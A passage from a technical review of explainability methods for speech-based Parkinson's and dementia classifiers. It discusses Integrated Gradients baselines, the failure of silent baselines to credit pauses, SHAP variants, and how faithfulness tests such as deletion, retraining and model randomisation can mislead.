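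Other paths from the baseline to the recording also satisfy these axioms. Every path gives attributions with the same total, but the split between inputs depends on the path. Suppose a score multiplies pause length by slowness, and both go from 0 to 1. If pause length rises first, the score stays at 0 until slowness starts to rise, so slowness gets all the credit. On the straight line, each gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs equally, and they offer a proof that no other single path always does.

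SHAP treats them equally too, by averaging over many paths that each switch on one feature at a time. The two methods can still disagree when both are exact and use the same baseline. For example, a score might equal the smaller of two signs, with a patient who has 1 for pauses and 3 for slowness, and a baseline of 0 for both. Pauses are always the smaller value along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives them the full credit of 1. SHAP gives 0.5 to each, since neither sign raises the score alone. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

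Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired those claims in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* by proving that four other sets of axioms each identify Integrated Gradients uniquely within a class of baseline methods. These proofs support the formula, but it satisfies completeness for any baseline, so the user still has to choose one.

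### Adding up the steps

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five steps, the points for the pause score are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, it is 0.96.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′), and using more steps if the two differ. This check takes little computation and is worth reporting, but it only tests the total, so it can miss errors in different inputs that cancel out. It also doesn't show whether the baseline was well chosen.

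### Waveform, spectrogram, embedding or word

Integrated Gradients can assign scores at several points in a speech model, including the waveform, where every sample gets its own score. If the baseline is silence, every point on the path is the same recording at a lower volume, so the method tracks how the output changes as the volume rises from zero. This can go wrong if the network normalizes the volume first. Every audible copy then gives the same output, so the output changes only in a jump at zero volume, which the method's steps miss. The attributions then sum to roughly zero, and the completeness check should reveal the problem.

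Waveform scores are also hard to interpret because a sound's pitch is a pattern across many samples. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) examined a network that predicts a speaker's sex from the waveform. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a different method that also works backwards through the network. The scores over time were spread fairly evenly across the loud parts of the recording. When they converted the scores to frequencies, they found that the network relied on a pitch of 180 to 200 Hz, which is typical of women's voices, and its overtones.

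Even the timing of waveform scores is approximate. In *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) placed household sounds at known times in ten-second clips and trained a classifier on which sounds each clip contained, without giving it the times. They then applied Integrated Gradients with a silent baseline and 50 steps, and averaged the absolute scores over tenths of a second. For each sound, they measured how long the highlighted and true stretches overlapped, as a fraction of the total time covered by either. This fraction averaged 0.39, compared with 0.19 for random scores. For speech it was only 0.32, although the classifier almost always recognised that speech was present.

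Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the attributions are wrong. The classifier keeps only the strongest value of each internal feature over the clip, so it may use only a few informative moments. Clinicians therefore shouldn't assume that a highlighted half-second marks the start and end of a symptom.

To get scores for a spectrogram instead, researchers place an inverse Fourier transform in front of the model. The transform turns a spectrogram back into a waveform, so the combined system accepts spectrograms without retraining. Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) did this for a HuBERT classifier on PC-GITA in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*. They reused the original recording's phase, which is the position of each wave within its cycle, so only the energy in each spectrogram cell gets a score. With a silent baseline, the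 path still consists of quieter copies of the recording. The model's behaviour and the total credit stay the same, but the credit is divided among combinations of moment and frequency rather than moments alone.

*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends the formula to complex numbers, which represent energy and phase together, and proves that completeness still holds. It also shows why the choice of units matters, using a small network built by hand to distinguish slow waves from fast ones. Scores over time highlighted points at regular intervals, which revealed little about how the network worked, while scores over frequency highlighted the one component that each filter lets through.

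Another option is to score the vectors inside the network. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) does this at the output of wav2vec 2.0's first block, where each vector covers about 20 milliseconds, and sums the scores within each vector. Such scores explain only the layers above that point. If the scored vectors come from a later layer, each one also carries information from the rest of the recording, so a high score at 3.2 seconds may be due to a word spoken at 2 seconds.

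Shen and colleagues also averaged the scores within each word and discarded the scores between words. That is reasonable for their tasks of identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender or a spoken command. In a dementia study, the same step would remove every pause from the explanation.

For a classifier that reads transcripts, the natural place to apply Integrated Gradients is the word embedding, the vector that represents each word or fragment when it enters the network. Adding the scores for the vector's entries gives a score for the word. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The scores mostly fell on sensible phrases such as "how many", but they also showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

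### A silent baseline cannot credit a pause

Suppose a recording has one frame of speech, two of pause, and another of speech, with energies 1, 0, 0 and 1. A model measures quietness by adding up (1 − energy) over the frames, so the recording scores 2. The gradient for each frame is −1 at every input, so each frame's attribution is its baseline energy minus its actual energy.

| Baseline energy in every frame | Baseline score | Each speech frame | Each pause frame | Sum of attributions |
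|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (silence) | 4 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 (average) | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 (continuous speech) | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

All three rows use the same model and recording, and each satisfies completeness. With the silent baseline, the pauses receive zero attribution even though the model responds only to quietness. This is because the formula multiplies each gradient by the distance from the baseline, which is zero for a silent frame. The effect of quietness appears instead as negative scores on the speech, so a reader would conclude that this patient's talking made her look healthier and that her pauses did not matter.

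This is a serious problem for dementia classifiers, because frequent and long pauses are a recognised marker of dementia. Switching to SHAP doesn't help if it also represents absent frames by silence, since replacing a pause with silence changes nothing. The problem also occurs outside audio. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's prediction that the patient is in danger.

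Pauses in real recordings contain room noise, so their scores are rarely exactly zero. But the scores then depend on the difference between that noise and digital silence, so two patients with identical pauses could get different pause scores because one sat near a fan.

A different baseline can allow silence to receive credit. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) explained three detectors of synthetic speech using the average internal vector of genuine speech as the baseline. For one detector, AASIST, the explanations often marked unusually clean silence as strong evidence of a fake. The researchers then blended the silent stretches with typical silence from genuine recordings. At the original threshold, the share of fakes that AASIST accepted rose from 4% to nearly 100%. But with a readjusted threshold, its error rate rose only from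 4.06% to 5.08%, so the silence affected the overall level of the detector's scores much more than its ability to separate fakes from genuine speech. Both effects would have been hard to find with a baseline that gives silence no credit.

### No baseline is neutral

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces a model output near zero. For an image classifier, a black image often meets both conditions. Clinical speech classifiers have no obvious equivalent, because their training recordings all contain speech from patients or controls. A classifier might treat a minute of silence as one very long pause and give it a dementia probability of 0.90. With that baseline, the attributions for a patient with a probability of 0.80 would sum to −0.10 and explain why her score is lower than the score for silence.

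*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) measured how three general sound classifiers respond when silence, noise or an average replaces the whole clip. Two labelled the silent clip "Silence", with average scores of 0.61 and 0.33, and the third labelled it "Music", with an average of 0.19. All three gave noise labels to the noise, and one chose "White noise" for 969 of 1,100 clips. The classifiers therefore treated the replacements as sounds in their own right. A clinical classifier has no "Silence" or "White noise" label, so its response to such an input would appear as a higher or lower probability of disease.

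Pauses differ from a noise baseline, so they can get credit. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses such a baseline to explain models that detect depression from brain recordings. Its noise has the same mean and variance as the training data, without its patterns over time. In speech, though, noise resembles breathiness or hoarseness, which are signs of a voice disorder. A breathy patient's recording may therefore be close to the baseline, and the breathiness may get too little credit.

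An average input is a sensible baseline for named features, spectrograms and internal vectors, but not for waveforms, where positive and negative values cancel and the average of many recordings is close to silence. Staněk and colleagues rejected an all-zero vector because it is unlike anything the network processes in speech, and an average that included fakes because it could hide the artefacts they were looking for. By the same reasoning, a dementia study could average over healthy controls only. That average would still be an odd baseline, because it holds one unchanging sound for the whole recording.

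For transcripts, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros for every word. This vector corresponds to no word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Other options are the mask token, which BERT is trained to replace with a likely word, and the padding token, which fills up short inputs. Mask tokens are familiar to the model, although a text made only of them is not. Models normally learn to ignore padding, so their response to a transcript made only of padding may be arbitrary. If the transcript marks pauses with their own symbol, that symbol differs from all three baselines, so Integrated Gradients can credit a pause in cases where it could not for a waveform model with a silent baseline.

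The choice of baseline can change results substantially. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested baselines on 500 images, using a measure based on deletion and insertion tests, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. Blurring a spectrogram would spread speech into the pauses, so the pauses could receive some credit, but it would barely alter a steady vowel, which is the main task in many Parkinson's recordings.

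### Averaging over many recordings

Instead of looking for one good baseline, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average over many. Their method, expected gradients, repeatedly draws a random recording x′ from the training data and a random position α between 0 and 1:

EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

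As in SHAP, the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction for the background recordings. In the four-frame example, suppose each frame contains speech in half of the background recordings and silence in the other half. A pause gets +1 when compared with speech and 0 when compared with silence, so its average attribution is +0.5.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with ordinary Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmarks, using synthetic data. Expected gradients scored better on 17, mostly by a few percent. The benchmarks all keep or remove the top features of the same data in different ways, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent tests would.

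GradientSHAP, which Mancini and colleagues applied alongside Integrated Gradients, is based on expected gradients and can also add noise to the input. In Captum, an attribution library, it defaults to five samples, no noise and, if the user supplies no baselines, a baseline of zeros. For a waveform, these defaults amount to Integrated Gradients with silence as the baseline, estimated at five random points. For the pause score min(x, 1) at x = 2, the correct attribution is 1, but 37.5% of runs with five random points give either 0.4 or less or 1.6 or more. The equivalent tool in the SHAP library requires background data and draws 200 samples by default, which reduces the typical error on the pause score to about 0.07.

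A paper that reports only "GradientSHAP" could therefore have used hundreds of recordings as baselines or none. Mancini and colleagues do not name a baseline for either method in their main text, so readers cannot tell whether pauses could have received any credit in their Parkinson's explanations.

Averaging over background recordings still requires someone to choose them, as with SHAP's background data. Their frames also have to line up with those of the patient's recording. If shorter background recordings are padded with silence, pauses late in the patient's recording are compared with a mostly silent baseline and lose credit again. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background in images.

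The inputs along the path can also be unrealistic. If the baseline is another speaker's recording, the midpoint is a mixture of both waveforms at half volume, with two people describing the Cookie Theft picture at once. Few clinical classifiers are trained on anything like that, and their gradients there may have little to do with how they handle a single speaker. A silent baseline avoids this problem on the waveform, because a quieter copy of a recording still sounds like speech. Silence therefore gives the most realistic path, but Integrated Gradients cannot credit pauses when it is the baseline.

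### Other paths

A different path between the same endpoints might avoid the strangest inputs. Sarpong and Commey list paths that adapt to the model, paths that move from blurred to sharp versions of an image, and paths that a generative model defines. The coarse-to-fine path in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* was also less sensitive to the baseline, with scores between 0.314 and 0.345 for the same three baselines. Those results are for images, and the path may not suit speech.

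Changing the path does not solve the pause problem. In the four-frame example, a silent frame starts and ends at 0 and the gradient is −1 throughout, so any credit from moving its energy away from 0 cancels when the energy returns, and its score is still 0. More complex models can give the frame a nonzero score if its energy rises and falls along the path, but that score will depend on the path chosen.

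Kechris and colleagues note that working in another domain allows more specific baselines, such as the same recording with some components filtered out. A researcher could remove one frequency band and estimate how much it contributed to a Parkinson's prediction. The path then stays close to the patient's own voice, but the scores cover only the part that was removed. A generative model could in principle produce realistic speech at every step between two complete recordings, but the explanation would then depend on what that model had learned about speech and whether it could reproduce disordered voices.

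## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests can miss

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation shows how the program reached it. Similarly, a neurologist who sees long pauses highlighted next to a dementia prediction could wrongly assume that the model relied on them.

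Faithfulness is also different from accuracy. If a classifier labels a healthy man as having Parkinson's disease because his recording contains an electrical hum, an explanation that highlights the hum is faithful, although the prediction is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against testing faithfulness with correct answers supplied by people. They also advise against asking people whether an explanation looks right, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model.

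Explanations that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in the predictions.

There is no standard definition of a model's reasoning, so researchers test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions:

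- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so they should get the same explanations.
- A model that makes similar predictions for similar inputs reasons about them similarly, so their explanations should be similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

None of these is strictly true. Two dementia classifiers could agree on every speaker in a test set even if one uses pauses and the other uses vocabulary. A pause may also matter only when it comes before an easy word. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, rather than judging it faithful or unfaithful overall.

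### Why a correct total is not enough

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. If the correct scores include +0.18 for pauses and −0.03 for pitch, swapping them leaves the total unchanged but gives a false account of the model. Any list of numbers can be made complete by adding the missing amount to one of them.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy other axioms, which rule out arbitrary swaps like this one. But their scores depend partly on the model's outputs for inputs that may be very different from the patient's recording, so even an exactly computed score can misrepresent how the model treats recordings like hers.

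### Measuring the effect of removal

Most faithfulness tests remove the highest-scored parts of an input and measure how much the prediction changes. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, define two such tests for dementia transcripts, where P is the predicted probability of dementia:

deletion = P(original) − P(top-scored words masked)

insertion = P(top-scored words restored) − P(masked starting text)

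Both measures should be positive if the top-scored words support the dementia prediction. The insertion test has to start from a transcript with other words hidden too, usually all of them. If only the top-scored words were hidden, restoring them would recreate the original transcript, and the two measures would always be equal.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a related pair. Here f is the probability of whichever class the model originally predicted:

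comprehensiveness = f(original) − f(original without the top-scored words)

sufficiency = f(original) − f(top-scored words only)

An explanation does well if comprehensiveness is high, meaning the prediction depended on the words it picked out, and sufficiency is low, meaning those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Hase and colleagues compute each measure with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words removed or kept, then average the results.

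Audio researchers often turn the attributions into a mask that keeps the highlighted cells of a spectrogram and fades out the rest. Let c be the model's confidence in its predicted class for the full recording, and m its confidence in the same class for the masked one. Three measures that Mancini and colleagues applied to Parkinson's recordings usually take these forms, averaged over all recordings:

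Average Increase = 100 if m > c, otherwise 0

Average Decrease = 100 × max(0, c − m) / c

input fidelity = 100 if the predicted class stays the same, otherwise 0

If the confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60 in a two-class model, the recording adds nothing to Average Increase, counts as a 25% decrease, and still scores 100 for fidelity. All three measures resemble sufficiency, and a mask that keeps the whole recording gets a perfect Average Decrease of 0 and fidelity of 100, so they need to be paired with a measure of how little the mask keeps. Another weakness of Average Increase is that it counts any rise in confidence as a success. Faded cells are nearly silent, so a classifier that associates silence with disease may become more confident about patients regardless of what the mask highlights.

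### Why removal needs a random control

Suppose a woman says "well the um boy is getting the thing and falling", and a classifier gives her transcript a 0.80 probability of dementia. The highest attributions go to "um" and "thing". Masking both words lowers the probability by 0.18, to 0.62, which seems to confirm the explanation.

The table gives the drop from masking each word for two classifiers that would both produce this result. In this simplified example, the drops add up when a tester masks several words.

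| Masked words | Drop for classifier A | Drop for classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "um" | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| "thing" | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| "well" | 0.09 | 0 |
| "boy" | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Any one of the other six words | 0.08 | 0 |
| **"um" and "thing"** | **0.18** | **0.18** |
| **Average of all 45 possible pairs** | **0.17** | **0.03** |

Classifier A reacts mostly to the masking itself. Masking the top-scored pair lowers its output by only 0.01 more than masking an average pair, and 12 of the 45 pairs, including the top-scored one, produce a drop of at least 0.18. For classifier B, no other pair produces a drop close to that of the top-scored pair. The deletion score of 0.18 is therefore good evidence for classifier B's explanation and almost none for classifier A's. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a study reports deletion scores without a random control.

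The random parts should also match the top-scored parts in size and shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased half of each photograph in a bird dataset and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy was 71% when they erased scattered random pixels but 28% when they erased one random rectangle. If an attribution highlights one continuous half-second of speech, the control should be other continuous half-seconds, not 25 scattered frames of 20 milliseconds.

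Hase and colleagues compare explanation methods with random search, which samples many sets of words and keeps the one that scores best on the measure in question. It is therefore not a random control. For classifier A above, it could find "boy" and "um", with a drop of 0.19. Random search beat Integrated Gradients on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for all five text datasets in their main results. Integrated Gradients therefore missed words that affected the predictions more than the ones it picked, but it may still have done better than an average random choice.

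Deletion tests can miss redundant evidence, even with a random control. If a long pause and an "um" are each enough for a dementia label, masking only one changes nothing, so both wrongly appear unimportant. It is worth also running an insertion test that starts from an empty input, which would detect both because restoring either one raises the probability of that label.

### Inputs unlike the training data

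The main objection to removal tests is that masked transcripts and half-erased spectrograms are unlike anything in the model's training data, so a drop in confidence might come more from the strangeness of the input than from the loss of information.

Hase and colleagues think this argument needs refining, because with one trained model there is no doubt that masking the words caused the drop. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but if that data contained no masked inputs, the model's response to them depends heavily on its random starting weights and training settings. They give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just a mask token, which never appeared in training, so every explanation involves an essentially arbitrary output.

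One proposal is to train the model on masked inputs too. In a test of this approach, each training text was paired with a copy that had the same label but between 50% and 95% of its words masked. The extra training lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. On one question-answering dataset, it also lowered the comprehensiveness score that random search could reach from 55.8 to 31.6 points. This suggests that ordinary models score high partly because masked texts are unlike the texts they were trained on. The new scores apply only to the model with the extra training, so clinicians would have to use that model.

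Speech makes the problem worse, because testers often remove a word from a recording by replacing it with silence, which creates a pause. If a patient says "um" for 0.4 seconds between pauses of 0.6 and 0.5 seconds, silencing the "um" leaves a single pause of 1.5 seconds. Losing the "um" might lower the predicted probability of dementia by 0.06 while the longer pause raises it by 0.10, for a net rise from 0.80 to 0.84. The deletion score would then be negative, even though the attribution correctly gave the "um" a positive value.

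Replacing words that made a speaker seem healthy with silence removes a healthy sign and adds an unhealthy one, a pause, so the test makes those words look more important than they are. If an attribution correctly ranks the pauses highest, replacing them with silence changes almost nothing, so the deletion score is close to zero.

A random control helps here too. If silencing other words of the same length raises the probability to 0.90 on average, and silencing the "um" gives a result 0.06 lower, that difference is the effect of losing the "um". This correction is exact only if the new pauses all have the same effect, but a pause in the middle of a fluent phrase may matter more than one that extends an existing pause. Testers can avoid adding a pause by cutting the word out and joining the ends, but that shortens the recording and can create abrupt joins that no speaker produces.

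The remedy that Hase and colleagues tested on text could also backfire with audio. Adding random silences to the training recordings of both patients and controls would make pauses less useful for telling the groups apart, so the classifier would learn to rely less on a real sign of dementia.

### Removing features and retraining

Another response to the objection is to train a new model on the altered inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues call this remove and retrain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They compute attributions for every training and test image, replace the highest-scored pixels with an average colour, train a new network from scratch, and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means that the removed pixels contained more information about the label. They train five networks for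 each setting because results vary between runs.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5% without retraining. Networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

When the model was retrained on images with pixels removed, removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients or plain gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. Two methods that combine the scores from many noisy copies of an image did much better, because removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy far more than random removal did.

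These results are weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients than they seem, because the test measures the accuracy of retrained models, not the model that produced the attributions. If the original dementia classifier relied on pauses, a classifier retrained without them could reach the same accuracy using vocabulary. Accuracy would then not drop, even though the attributions described the original model correctly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

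*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy on small images held until 70% of the pixels had been removed, starting with those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients or by DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. Accuracy dropped earlier with other methods' rankings, so redundancy alone cannot explain this. But those other methods tended to produce smoother maps, and smoothing the scores of a method proposed in the paper improved that method's result too.

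Song and colleagues found that this effect is general. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, but blurring maps before the test improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for a newer version of the test. They also proved that a map can score better after losing all its information about the model. For example, if the label depends on only one of two inputs, a map that always marks that input gets the best possible score, even for a model that uses the other one. Retraining therefore mostly tests whether the highlighted parts contain information about the diagnosis, which is useful to know but does not measure faithfulness to a particular model.

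Small datasets add to the uncertainty in clinical speech. On the 48 ADReSS test speakers, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about six points, so a drop of five points after removing the top-scored features could easily be due to chance. Training several networks averages out differences between runs, but the uncertainty from having so few test speakers remains.

### Randomising the model

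Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that changes the model and keeps the inputs the same. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working back, and recomputed the attributions at each step. A method that still gives the same attributions after the learned weights are gone cannot be explaining what the network learned.

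Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Plain gradients passed, and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The ranking of its signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the ranking of absolute scores stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map.

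The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the distance between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels get large scores whatever the gradients are. With a silent baseline, the loud parts of a spectrogram would stand out in the same way, even if the network were untrained. A heat map that follows the vowels is therefore not evidence that the classifier has learned anything about vowels.

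Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised at least 95% of them. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients still traced the digit's shape, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. The label-shuffling test also works for random forests, which have no weights to randomise. A research team could shuffle its training speakers' diagnoses, retrain, and check whether the SHAP chart changes.

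Later papers question how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that Guided Backpropagation, which had failed earlier, passes when each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. Its earlier failure was therefore partly due to the choice of task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, produce different maps when the network's weights are randomized. But it suggests that random weights make the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. The maps could then change because they are noisier, not because the method tracks what the network has learned.

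Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A program that converted the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because different weights would give different numbers.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examine what a person can conclude about a model from attributions alone. Suppose a clinician sees the attribution for a patient's pause length and wants to know whether slightly longer pauses would raise or lower the predicted risk. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, no way of interpreting scores from a complete and linear method can guarantee a better answer than guessing.

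Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete, in the usual sense, and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously near the patient's value and that some of the baseline or background data lie outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the patient with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this for most behaviours. Given two possible behaviours near the patient, any rule for telling them apart from the attributions then satisfies

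sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second. Each is calculated for the model that shows the behaviour but makes it hardest to recognise. A coin flip recognises each behaviour with probability 0.5, so its specificity and sensitivity add up to 1, which is the limit.

The proof uses a model with one feature and one baseline. By completeness, the attribution must equal the model's output for the patient minus its output for the baseline. The table shows four models that predict dementia risk from standardised pause length alone. The patient's value is 1, the baseline is 0, and each model's output is linear between the listed points.

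| Model | Output at 0 (baseline) | At 0.8 | At 1 (patient) | At 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the patient | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Falling near the patient | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Flat near the patient | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Rising near the patient, higher baseline | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |

The first three models give the same attribution, although longer pauses would raise the risk in one, lower it in another and make no difference in the third. The last behaves exactly like the first near the patient, yet its attribution is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues show that changing a flexible model's behaviour far from the patient can always produce any chosen attribution without changing its behaviour near her. The same construction works for many features because attributions are linear and the model can be a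 sum of such functions.

The theorem covers only complete and linear attribution methods, but Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The plain gradient, which the theorem does not cover, reliably shows whether the output responds to a feature for small enough changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a 2024 result, apparently the journal version of this theorem, as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP has both.

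The theorem does not cover linear models, so it does not apply to the logistic regression in the German Alzheimer's study when SHAP explains its log-odds. A random forest does not meet the second assumption as stated, because its output changes in steps. The proof also does not cover features that are either present or absent, such as whole words in a transcript. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

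The theorem concerns the worst case across all models of a type, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five datasets of named features and three of images. They used the explanations to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the named features, plain gradients and other methods that look only at the area around the input sometimes did much better. None of the datasets contained speech, but the results make it unsafe to assume that SHAP and Integrated Gradients will do better on a trained clinical network.

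### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature affects the output near a patient's value, one can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, n trials never give a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability of at least

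1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range and ε is the smallest change in the output worth detecting. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five trials detect a real effect 92% of the time. The cost grows quickly when features can interact: testing ten features together takes about 20,000 trials for a similar detection rate.

To test, for example, whether a clinical classifier's prediction would change if the patient's pauses were 10% shorter, a researcher can shorten the pauses in the recording and run the classifier again. The objection that altered inputs don't resemble real speech is weaker here, because a recording with slightly shorter pauses still sounds like ordinary speech, provided the edits are clean. The result applies only to that change, recording and model, but it does not depend on a baseline or on how an attribution score is interpreted.

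## Faithfulness results for Parkinson's and dementia classifiers

Researchers have rarely applied these tests to clinical speech. Most of the 30 deep-learning studies in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* relied mainly on qualitative readings of the explanations. One study of Parkinson's disease and one of dementia did measure faithfulness, and both tested Integrated Gradients.

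### Heat maps for a Parkinson's detector

In a study first posted in November 2024, Mancini and colleagues compared six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, for explaining a HuBERT classifier on the 100 PC-GITA speakers. They also combined the maps, keeping either the cells highlighted in any map or only those highlighted in all of them.

La Quatra, Turco and colleagues (2024) designed the classifier and its ten folds in *Exploiting Foundation Models and Speech Enhancement for Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech*. Each fold holds out about ten speakers for testing, balanced by sex and diagnosis. Each speaker appears in only one test set and never in that fold's training data, so HuBERT cannot score well by recognising voices whose diagnoses it learned in training. In that paper, HuBERT's accuracy averaged 81.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points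 between folds.

Mancini and colleagues concluded that the explanations agree with the classifier but often give experts little useful information. Later papers summarise this result in nearly opposite ways. Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *RECA-PD*, cite it as showing that the maps are faithful, though hard to read even for speech researchers. *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (2025) cites what appears to be the same study as evidence that traditional interpretability techniques "fail" for this task.

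The published faithfulness scores do not firmly support either summary. The differences between methods are small compared with the spread of the scores, so they don't establish whether Integrated Gradients or GradientSHAP is more faithful to this model. But the spread may exaggerate the uncertainty in these differences, because all six methods could score badly on a fold with several speakers whom HuBERT classifies with low confidence. Subtracting one method's score from another's within each fold would remove that shared variation.

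A more serious problem is that the published results include no random masks for comparison, although some of the measures give high scores to uninformative masks. If a mask silenced every recording, HuBERT would receive the same input each time and always give it the same label. In La Quatra and colleagues' results, HuBERT assigns the Parkinson's label to 76% of patients' recordings and 14% of controls', or about 45% overall. The silent mask would therefore score 45 for input fidelity if HuBERT labelled silence as Parkinson's, and 55 if it labelled silence as healthy. A random mask that leaves half the speech audible could score much higher.

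Masking might also push HuBERT towards one diagnosis. La Quatra and colleagues tested their classifiers on 40 other speakers, recorded outside the soundproof booth. HuBERT labelled 92% of the patients' recordings as Parkinson's, but also 57% of the controls'. If masked spectrograms affect it the same way, predictions for patients would stay the same under almost any mask, but many predictions for controls would flip. Separate fidelity scores for patients and controls would show this.

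### A classifier trained on the maps alone

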